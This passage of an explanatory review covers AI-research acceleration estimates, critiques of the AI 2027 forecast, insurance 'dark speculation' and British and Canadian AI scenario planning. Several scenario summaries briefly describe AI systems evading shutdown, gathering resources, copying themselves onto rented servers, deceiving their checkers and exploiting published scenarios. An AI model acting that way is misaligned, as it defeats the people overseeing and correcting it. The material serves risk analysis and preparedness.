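The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

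METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities, which was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

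METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of an increase of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure, and calculate that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is compatible with the 75% grade from July, because that grade averages many measures. But AI-driven acceleration matters more than most of them, because the scenario's takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research. In February the authors had found this measure behind schedule.

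Outsiders cannot see a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR kept the right to disclose that it had done so. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the missing material includes the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and has not seen the full report. METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

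A doubling of overall progress would require AI to speed up researchers by far more than two times. Cotra's reasoning starts from the fact that better models come partly from more computing power in training and partly from better methods. If training compute grows at its usual rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Better methods in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight,

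rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute grows at its usual rate, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that ten times as much labour is needed. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

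Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later decided that they could not support such a strong conclusion. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli observes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers had suddenly become more productive would have good reason to let them run more experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic did so, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Tadepalli bases that assumption on Anthropic's incentives, not on figures for what it spent.

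Tadepalli also finds the staff polls implausible. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45. If AI makes researchers seven times as productive, taking it away would cut progress to (1/7)^0.55, or about 34% of its former rate. Losing 91% of experimental compute would slow progress by the same amount, since 0.09^0.45 is also about 0.34. Anthropic should then prefer losing 90% of that compute to losing its AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked them to compare the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the answer understates the total benefit of AI.

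Besides using METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extending recent trends to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which ideas to pursue.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
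| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability gain on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Run the team's full model, keeping only the paths that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the dates depend on data from Anthropic, so the methods behind them are less separate than they look. The full model had also just failed a test. In August, Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. The authors published quickly, warned of possible errors and called their search for the model's mistake highly preliminary. The mistake made the model's forecast too slow, which is some reason to take earlier dates seriously but a poor basis for choosing a particular month.

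The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so if governments or companies do, a missed date will not show that the authors were wrong. Going from automated AI research to AI that is better than experts at everything requires a further assumption. Tadepalli points out that many people with longer timelines expect a bottleneck there, such as the time needed to collect data in other fields, and METR's report doesn't address it.

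Some people who take the danger seriously also think the update goes too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback should things take longer.

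### Readers in government and a sequel

Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the US might ever have to pause AI development, the question on which the scenario's two endings depend. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. Kokotajlo later testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, on 30 September 2026.

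By then his group had moved from predicting to advising. In 2025 the authors had insisted that *AI 2027* was not a recommendation. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in July 2026, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments strike a verifiable deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and they use the time to learn how to make AI safe and to spread its benefits. World output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the middle of the decade. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, on Alexander's blog, calls the document a wish list and a positive vision.

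People who want faster AI development soon criticised the plan. A sympathetic reader made a more searching comment on the project's own site, and thought that the story took its politics for granted. By 2028 American leaders seem to have adopted the AI safety community's view that superintelligence is coming and that any policy must include China. The reader also asked why the government never takes over the AI companies, given the legal powers and political motives it would have. The plan's timing is also a problem, because it assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Four months after publishing it, the project said that AI might be doing all the research in 2027.

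The same people now forecast the danger and campaign for a response to it, which gives them a motive to predict early dates. Their record is somewhat reassuring, because they publicly lengthened their timelines during 2025, even though this weakened the case for urgency, and published a grade of 65% on their own predictions.

### One vivid story or several

Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* predates *AI 2027*, but its warnings about fictional scenarios apply closely. One warning is about anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first figure one hears. *AI 2027*'s authors had to add a note about their later medians, which suggests that readers remembered the date in the title better than the uncertainty around it.

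Brookings also warns about availability, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it is easy to picture. A story makes one future much easier to picture than its rivals, and detail makes this worse. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, although a suspension together with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. By the same logic, a story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only an 11% chance of happening in full, and *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps.

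Brookings also warns that frightened people pay less attention to probabilities. FutureSearch's reviewer advised people to read the whole of *AI 2027* only if they had strong nerves, and admitted being scared of what the public did not yet know about AI. Fear did not overwhelm the reviewer's judgement, since they moved the forecast by only one year, but a professional forecaster is probably better protected from this effect than most readers.

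Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that vague claims about the future are worse. Writing out the whole course of events made them notice questions and connections they had missed. It also made their mistakes easier to correct, since a critic can point to the month in which the story goes wrong. They compared their task to predicting how a third world war would go. They called this impossible but still worth attempting, just as the American military rehearses a war over Taiwan. They also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, so that theirs would not be the only one.

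The AI Futures Project has also proposed "scenario scrutiny", in which anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible story of how it makes the world better. Suppose a government wants AI companies to stop training any model that fails a safety test. The writer has to decide who runs the test, what happens when the company disputes the result, and whether a foreign rival three months behind uses the pause to overtake. A proposal that sounds sensible in a paragraph may not work once these details are filled in. But an advocate can also write a story in which every obstacle is easily overcome, as the reader of Plan A suspected, so scenario scrutiny is a much harder test if opponents write the story.

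The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios that vary by how fast AI advances and how many organisations control the most advanced systems. It consulted outside experts on the drafts. The two endings of *AI 2027* cover a narrower range because they share everything up to the autumn of 2027, including the speed of progress. A planner with only those two endings would have no scenario for testing how a policy would work if AI advanced half as fast.

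A set of scenarios can also mislead. Five scenarios look equally likely unless the authors attach probabilities, and some go out of date quickly. In the slowest of the five, "The Plateau", models in 2026 still make mistakes in basic reasoning and a shortage of data holds back progress. But by April 2026, Mythos Preview was finding security flaws that people had missed for decades. A planner who gave all five scenarios equal weight would by then have been spending a fifth of their effort on one that had already proved wrong.

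## Insurance methods: putting numbers on disasters that have not happened

A planner with several scenarios and no probabilities can't tell which deserves the most attention. Underwriters, who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price, deal with this problem by taking a description of a possible loss and estimating how likely it is and what it would cost. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that underwriters do this routinely for imagined disasters involving frontier AI. They call the whole process "dark speculation", in which one group imagines catastrophes and another estimates their likelihood and cost.

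The proposal would change what AI researchers usually mean by modelling a risk. In finance, a risk model normally contains equations and probability distributions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* observes that in AI it tends to be a step-by-step account of how harm could come about, with less emphasis on numbers. The proposal comes from Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written about American drug regulation, and Carson Ezell, Pratyush Mallick and Alexandria Westray of Harvard College. They posted the proposal in November 2025 and revised it in December. It sets out a procedure and a mathematical model but reports no trial.

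### Disasters missing from the list

Most risk analysis starts from a list of things that can go wrong. A regulator who worries that a new drug will harm the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and what it does to a patient, but needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, the list is incomplete, and better statistics can't fix that because nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has thought of.

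People also tend to fill in the list from memory. Carpenter and colleagues call this the "Lucretius problem", a term they take from the writer Nassim Taleb for the tendency to believe that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote that a fool thinks the tallest mountain he has seen is the tallest there is. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best-known AI losses, a 2024 fraud in which criminals cloned the face and voice of a finance chief for a video call and took $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. An insurer who assumed that AI losses will never get much worse than this would be making the mistake Lucretius described.

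Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". Given enough time, history would reveal all of them. The purpose of dark speculation is to imagine the unknown ones before they happen.

### From a story to an estimate

The US Treasury already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. It asked insurers to suppose that at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The Treasury specified the amount of explosive, the wind and the neighbourhoods downwind. The insurers estimated their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical bills, although no such attack has happened in any city.

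Carpenter and colleagues would extend the exercise to AI and repeat it indefinitely:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of one AI disaster.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the disaster is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters watch for real disasters and update their estimates for those.
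4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined disasters into a single figure.
5. The agency publishes the story and the figures.
6. The agency writes a new story, and the process starts again.

The writers of each story must specify who acts (people, machines or nature), what they do and in what order. The most useful stories also include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In the paper's example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it through the New York subway during the morning rush, exposing 5,000 passengers. The writers can then add precautions, such as the AI company detecting the request and alerting the security services, who check laboratories for missing supplies. If underwriters price both versions, the difference shows roughly what the precautions are worth.

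One group writes the stories, and a separate group of underwriters estimates the risk. Carpenter and colleagues consider this separation critical, because a writer who has spent weeks on a gripping catastrophe may come to believe in it, while a sceptical underwriter can still give it a probability close to zero. But the separation helps only if the underwriters stay calm. If they are as frightened as the writers, one inflated estimate could raise the total enough for a regulator to ban or delay AI. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute a bad one.

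### The model and a worked example

The paper represents losses with a Lévy process, a mathematical tool for quantities that drift and fluctuate but sometimes jump. For one type of catastrophe the formula is

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

where

- X(t) is the running balance of gains and losses after t years
- α is the steady trend per year
- w(t) is random fluctuation, with an average of zero and a variance of t
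- σ sets the size of that fluctuation
- N is the number of catastrophes in those t years, which arrive at random at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year
- Z₁ is the loss from the first catastrophe, Z₂ the loss from the second, and so on, with an average of ξ (xi)

A household's bank balance behaves in much the same way. Wages and shopping produce the trend and the fluctuations, and an occasional large expense, such as a new roof, causes a sudden drop.

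Dark speculation ignores the trend and the fluctuations and estimates only the jumps. The expected loss from one type of catastrophe is λ × ξ a year, and Lévy processes have the convenient property that an analyst can add different types together:

expected annual loss = (λ × ξ for observed catastrophes) + (λ × ξ for imagined catastrophes)

Unimagined catastrophes stay out of the sum, since nobody can supply figures for them.

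To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a known type of event has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion. It adds 0.02 × $50 billion, or $1 billion, to the expected annual loss. The agency then writes a story about an event that has never happened, and the underwriters give it a 0.1% yearly chance and a cost of $5 trillion. This new event adds 0.001 × $5 trillion, or $5 billion, so it accounts for most of the new $6 billion total.

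The total depends heavily on the 0.1%, the figure the underwriters know least about. The table shows how the total changes if that figure is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Yearly chance of the imagined disaster | Its expected annual loss | Total, including the known event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 0.1% | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| 1% | $50 billion | $51 billion |

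The highest total is 34 times the lowest, and it would take a very long time to learn from experience which is right. The chance of a century passing without the disaster is 99% if the first row is correct, 90% if the second is, and still 37% if the third is.

The model also estimates how much not speculating lowers an analyst's total. If an analyst who never runs the exercise has a one in five chance of thinking of the imagined disaster anyway, that analyst's total will on average be 80% of $5 billion, or $4 billion, lower than the agency's. This difference doesn't measure the analyst's accuracy, because if the underwriters' $5 billion is far too high, an analyst who never thought of the disaster may be closer to the right answer.

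Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined disasters offer "no reality check". They assume that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero, making the result less precise without pushing it up or down. This assumption is generous when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If the true loss is $5 trillion, and half the underwriters guess ten times too low and half ten times too high, the average guess is about $25 trillion, or five times the true loss.

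### What insurers were doing about AI

While Carpenter and colleagues were proposing a bigger role for underwriters, many insurers were trying to exclude AI from their policies. Older policies seldom mention AI, so an insurer might have to pay for a risk it had never priced, such as an AI-related data breach claimed under cyber insurance or an AI's mistakes claimed under a policy for software errors. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are moving from this ambiguity to explicit terms, which more often exclude AI than cover it.

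In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the analytics company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. The shortest, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies only to "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Verisk expected insurers to adopt the clauses quickly, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already filed a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* describes commercial insurers as moving from "discussing to implementing" such terms. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion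 and uncertainty", according to Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Allen's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes four policy interventions to help the United States develop a robust AI insurance market.

Other insurers sell cover for AI risks. Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Several newer firms entered the market in 2025 and 2026, including Armilla, which covers up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which covers up to $50 million. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the public positions insurers had taken on these threats, just over half were offers of cover, about a fifth were exclusions, and the rest were unclear. They worked mainly from public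 materials, including marketing, and warn that actual contracts would show less cover.

Most of the new policies deal with ordinary business losses, such as invented facts, copyright claims and fraud with faked video. The imagined disaster in the worked example would cost 100,000 times the $50 million limit. Size is one obstacle. Another is that insurance depends on customers having their accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect about ten a year, costing $100 million, and will very rarely see more than 20. If all the companies rely on one AI model that has a 1% yearly chance of failing everywhere at once, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but in a year when the model fails, the insurer owes $10 billion. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers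 this kind of accumulated loss across many customers.

Insurance specialists disagree about how serious that problem is. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports the reinsurance broker's view that flaws in widely used models could cause simultaneous losses across industries and countries, and that existing methods struggle to model such losses. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* describes an actuaries' meeting in Toronto where specialists from a rival broker, Guy Carpenter, explored the thesis that AI alone does not create the single points of failure that usually worry catastrophe modellers, though they expected it to make cyber incidents more frequent and severe. Guy Carpenter's *Assessing the Current Landscape in AI Risk Quantification* (2026) describes existing cyber models as flexible enough to take in new technologies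 and scenarios. That is plausible for an outage at an AI provider, which resembles past cloud failures, but much less so for a loss of control over AI.

Insurers have also published their own disaster scenarios. In September 2026 AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI losses: a payment fraud using faked video, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. Hinton notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026) that they did not say which policy would pay for each. All four are familiar kinds of loss, so the exercise does little to address the Lucretius problem.

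Lloyd's, the London insurance market, comes closer to dark speculation, though not about AI. With Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, it modelled nine systemic disasters at three levels of severity. One was a cyberattack on a major payment system, which Lloyd's estimated would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion. For a later scenario, a volcanic eruption, Lloyd's (2024) estimated a cost of $1.6 trillion over five years and an expected loss of $14 billion after accounting for the likelihood. Dividing the expected loss by the cost implies a probability of roughly 0.9% over the five years.

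Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). According to EconoFact, OpenAI had not managed to buy as much cover as it might need for potential lawsuits.

### Can anyone price an event without precedent?

Cyber insurance is the closest test case. According to Semafor, insurers had little history to go on in the 2010s, priced the risk badly and suffered massive losses. They then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and built models from data. In *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, Swift (2026) similarly expects existing policies to absorb a few large AI losses before insurers treat AI as a separate line of business.

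Insurers can learn to price a new risk, but mainly from claims, which works when losses are frequent and survivable. Records of past claims help with fraud and data breaches, but they contain nothing about a disaster that happens once in a thousand years.

The Treasury's exercise is only a partial precedent for dark speculation, because insurers estimate losses but not probabilities. A physicist can calculate how far caesium will drift in a given wind, and an insurer knows which buildings it covers downwind, but neither knows how often terrorists will set off such a bomb. Dark speculation needs both the loss and the probability, and its worked example is fragile because of the probability estimate. Lloyd's could consult a long geological record to estimate how often eruptions occur.

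A detailed story makes losses easier to estimate but probabilities harder. The chance of a caesium bomb at one Atlanta street corner on one Tuesday morning is practically zero. To get a useful number, an underwriter has to decide what the story stands for. It could be any such bomb in Atlanta or any radiological attack in the United States, and these have very different probabilities. Stories can also overlap. If the agency writes ten about attacks on the power grid and adds up the estimates, it may count the same danger several times. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the events must not overlap, but none of their six steps includes a check for overlap.

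A precise total may also seem more reliable than it is. The agency's figure would carry the authority of professional underwriters, even if the most important input were a guess. People may also remember the wrong number. Lloyd's put the $1.6 trillion in the headline of its volcano announcement and left the $14 billion for the text. Carpenter and colleagues add that practising speculation could make analysts overconfident about what they have still not imagined. They also warn regulators against imposing the harshest restrictions just because an exercise produced a world-ending scenario.

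An uncertain estimate can still help someone make a decision. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of the disaster in the worked example and would cost $200 million a year. It would save $250 million a year if the lowest probability is right, $2.5 billion if the middle one is and $25 billion if the highest is, so it is worth buying in every case. If it cost $1 billion a year, it would be worth buying only if the middle or highest probability is right. The planner would then know where to direct further research, or might prefer a method that doesn't use probabilities. Publishing the whole range would serve readers better than a single total.

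### Language models as scenario writers

Writing hundreds of detailed disaster scenarios is slow, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help. But FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* reports that expert human forecasters noticed a flaw in how agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 estimated probabilities. The agents tended to picture the most extreme version of an event, explain correctly why it was unlikely, and then give that low probability to every version of the event.

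One question was whether the United States would carry out a drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela in the last eleven weeks of 2025. The agent put the chance at 15%, citing Venezuela's air defences and the shortage of troops for an invasion. In December the CIA hit an empty dock with a drone, which made the answer yes. Another agent gave a 7% chance that international inspectors would visit any Iranian nuclear site apart from the Bushehr power plant. It focused on the bombed enrichment sites, where Iran was refusing access, but inspectors had already been visiting undamaged sites for weeks.

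FutureSearch's warning about scenario planning is an extrapolation, since these agents were making forecasts, not writing scenarios. FutureSearch also admits that the Venezuelan strike was a surprise and that failures are easier to spot in hindsight. But the same habit would be especially harmful in dark speculation. If asked about attacks on the power grid, a model might describe a national blackout and judge it very unlikely, leaving the agency with no estimate for the smaller and likelier failures. FutureSearch recommends telling the model explicitly which range of outcomes to consider.

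Using one model for both jobs would also undo the separation between writers and underwriters, since the underwriter would share the writer's blind spots. And an AI system pursuing a harmful goal could study the published stories and choose something that nobody had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest keeping some stories private, although outsiders could not then check the estimates based on them.

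## Government planning: risk registers and a 2026 proposal to plan by capability

Officials who keep a national risk register face much the same difficulty as underwriters, because they rank dangers partly by probability. Britain's public register, which dates from 2008, is the open version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, from heatwaves to an attack on a NATO ally. Each risk in the classified assessment has a lead department that must plan for it.

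### How officials score a risk

The lead department first writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding very unlikely extremes. According to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this common standard stops officials from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. The scenario must be based on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent, all of which are scarce for AI disasters.

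Officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives these bands for likelihood:

| Score | Chance of the event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The chance covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster. For example, a flood that happens once in 50 years on average has a 2% chance each year. The chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, so it would score 4.

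The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, on the assumption that up to half the population develops symptoms. A water system failure that leaves people without drinking water also scores 5 for impact. Because 5 is the maximum, an AI disaster that killed most of the population could not score higher.

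### What the register leaves out

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this way of planning suits AI badly. Isaak Mengesha, of the University of Oxford, and four co-authors did the work in summer 2026 for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme. They write that the British assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk less likely than one in 100,000 years.

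Government documents only partly support the two-year figure, because the horizon has changed several times. An early version of the security assessment looked 20 years ahead, according to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*. The 2015 edition of the government's public register, the *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, looked five years ahead. A House of Lords committee found in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021) that the 2019 assessment covered only two years. In January 2023 a minister confirmed in a parliamentary debate that the main focus was by then on the next five years (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, 2023).

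The two-year figure therefore still applies to attacks but no longer to accidents. If an AI system escaped control without anyone intending it, officials in 2026 would presumably use the five-year horizon, which runs to 2031. For a terrorist's misuse of an AI model, they would look only two years ahead, to 2028.

The guide to the 2026 register gives no minimum likelihood, and its lowest band covers everything below 0.2%. Officials may in effect apply a minimum when they set aside unlikely extremes. But a minimum of one in 100,000 per year would exclude few of the AI disasters that worry researchers. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe in the next 75 years, spread evenly over the period, the annual chance is about one in 7,500, or 13 times that minimum. The chance over five years is about 0.07%, so the catastrophe would score 1 for likelihood, with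 a score of 5 for impact.

A bigger obstacle is the distinction between acute and chronic risks. An acute risk is a single event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk weakens the economy, security or way of life over many years. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance, and assesses these risks by a different method in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. This classification makes sense for job losses or a growing dependence on AI companies, but not for a sudden event such as an AI model copying itself onto rented servers.

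Departments must still consider how AI could worsen acute events. The 2026 guide notes, for instance, that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office was asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to including them, but said that the science and technology department's own AI risk register did (Jarvis, 2026). Five months later, the guide to the new national register still described AI as a chronic risk. The classified assessment may contain more, since the government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public version.

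### An influenza plan for a coronavirus

Britain's experience of COVID-19 is the main evidence that a country can rank a danger correctly and still prepare badly for it. Pandemics had been among the most serious risks on the register for more than a decade. The official in charge of the system told the Lords committee that governments around the world had regarded it as a model before COVID-19. But the planners had prepared mainly for influenza and did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease. Mengesha and colleagues say this made the response ineffective. A plan that relies on people staying at home when they feel ill misses every carrier who feels well, so during the outbreak the government has to arrange enough tests to find those carriers.

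Officials had also considered a coronavirus pandemic, but they badly underestimated it. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the Lords committee, said in the UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks* that the government had received advice to expect up to 100 deaths. More than 140,000 people in the UK had died by the time of his statement. A speaker in a later debate put the figure at 211,000 (Hansard, 2023).

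Forecasters were right that a serious pandemic was likely, although critics of forecasting often cite this failure. The mistake was to treat one kind of pandemic as representative of all of them. Weak oversight may have made things worse. The unit that ran the risk assessment had no power to audit other departments' plans, so it could not insist that a department prepare for its own scenario. Two witnesses from Cambridge, David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, told the committee that politicians have little incentive to prepare, because any one major disaster is unlikely to happen during a particular government's term and voters may see the preparation as a waste.

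Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the committee that Britain was weakest at "flexible responses that do not depend on having guessed what will happen". The committee wanted the government to put more effort into general resilience, the ability to cope with many kinds of shock. The government has since moved some way in this direction. It now plans for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of essential services, and keeps national stockpiles and expert teams for use in any emergency. The separate National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 kinds of emergency response in 2026, and for the first time reviewers deliberately looked for weaknesses in it.

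### Two official exercises in imagining AI futures

One month before the new register, Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios that replaced one from 2023. For the original set, its staff and more than 70 experts chose five important uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 version, the office made job displacement a sixth uncertainty, rewrote all the scenarios, and scored each from 1 to 5 on all six uncertainties.

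| World | AI capability | Breadth of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a capability score of 1 means AI much more capable than the systems of mid-2026. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and defences mostly keep up with attacks. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable but there is far more trouble, because anyone can download models nearly as good as the best and remove their safeguards. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which gather resources and avoid being shut down.

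In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most tasks that a person could do remotely, and the two scenarios differ largely in their economic effects. In Augmented Growth, people keep supervising the work and unemployment stays stable, while in Transformation Economy, companies replace workers with AI and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything from 2029. The leading system has hidden goals, already controls critical services and deceives the people who are supposed to check it.

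The office deliberately gave no probabilities. It also assumed that the British government does nothing new, so that officials can test how a policy would fare in each scenario. An official planning a retraining scheme, for example, could see whether it would still work if half of displaced workers never found another job, as happens in the Transformation Economy scenario. The office admits that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, which law or public distrust could prevent.

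Canada had held a smaller exercise the year before. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, the workshop's report, describe five futures that differ in how fast AI improves, how well people can control it and how many developers are at the frontier:

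- In "AI Stall", progress stops and the main danger is misuse of existing systems.
- In "Precarious Precipice", AI is advanced and mostly controllable, but people gradually hand over decisions to it.
- In "Hypercompetition", two or more rivals have superintelligence that they can control, and may go to war.
- In "Hyperpower", a single actor controls superintelligence and could become a global tyrant.
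- In "Rogue ASI", nobody can control the superintelligence.

Three of these five futures involve superintelligence, but the organisers picked them to illustrate neglected dangers, so that share doesn't indicate how likely superintelligence is. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments should prepare for its arrival within five years. They also want governments to prevent anyone from building it, or AI with roughly human-level abilities, until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. The participants may not all have agreed with the report.

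Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest international cooperation as the response to all three superintelligence scenarios. If the leading AI powers refuse, they say, other countries should lay the foundations of an agreement that those powers could join later. But a Canadian official who learned tomorrow that an AI system had escaped would need to know whom to call and what they could legally order, which this response doesn't cover. The British scenarios don't cover it either, because the science office wrote them for every area of policy and left departments to work out the details.

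### Planning without probabilities

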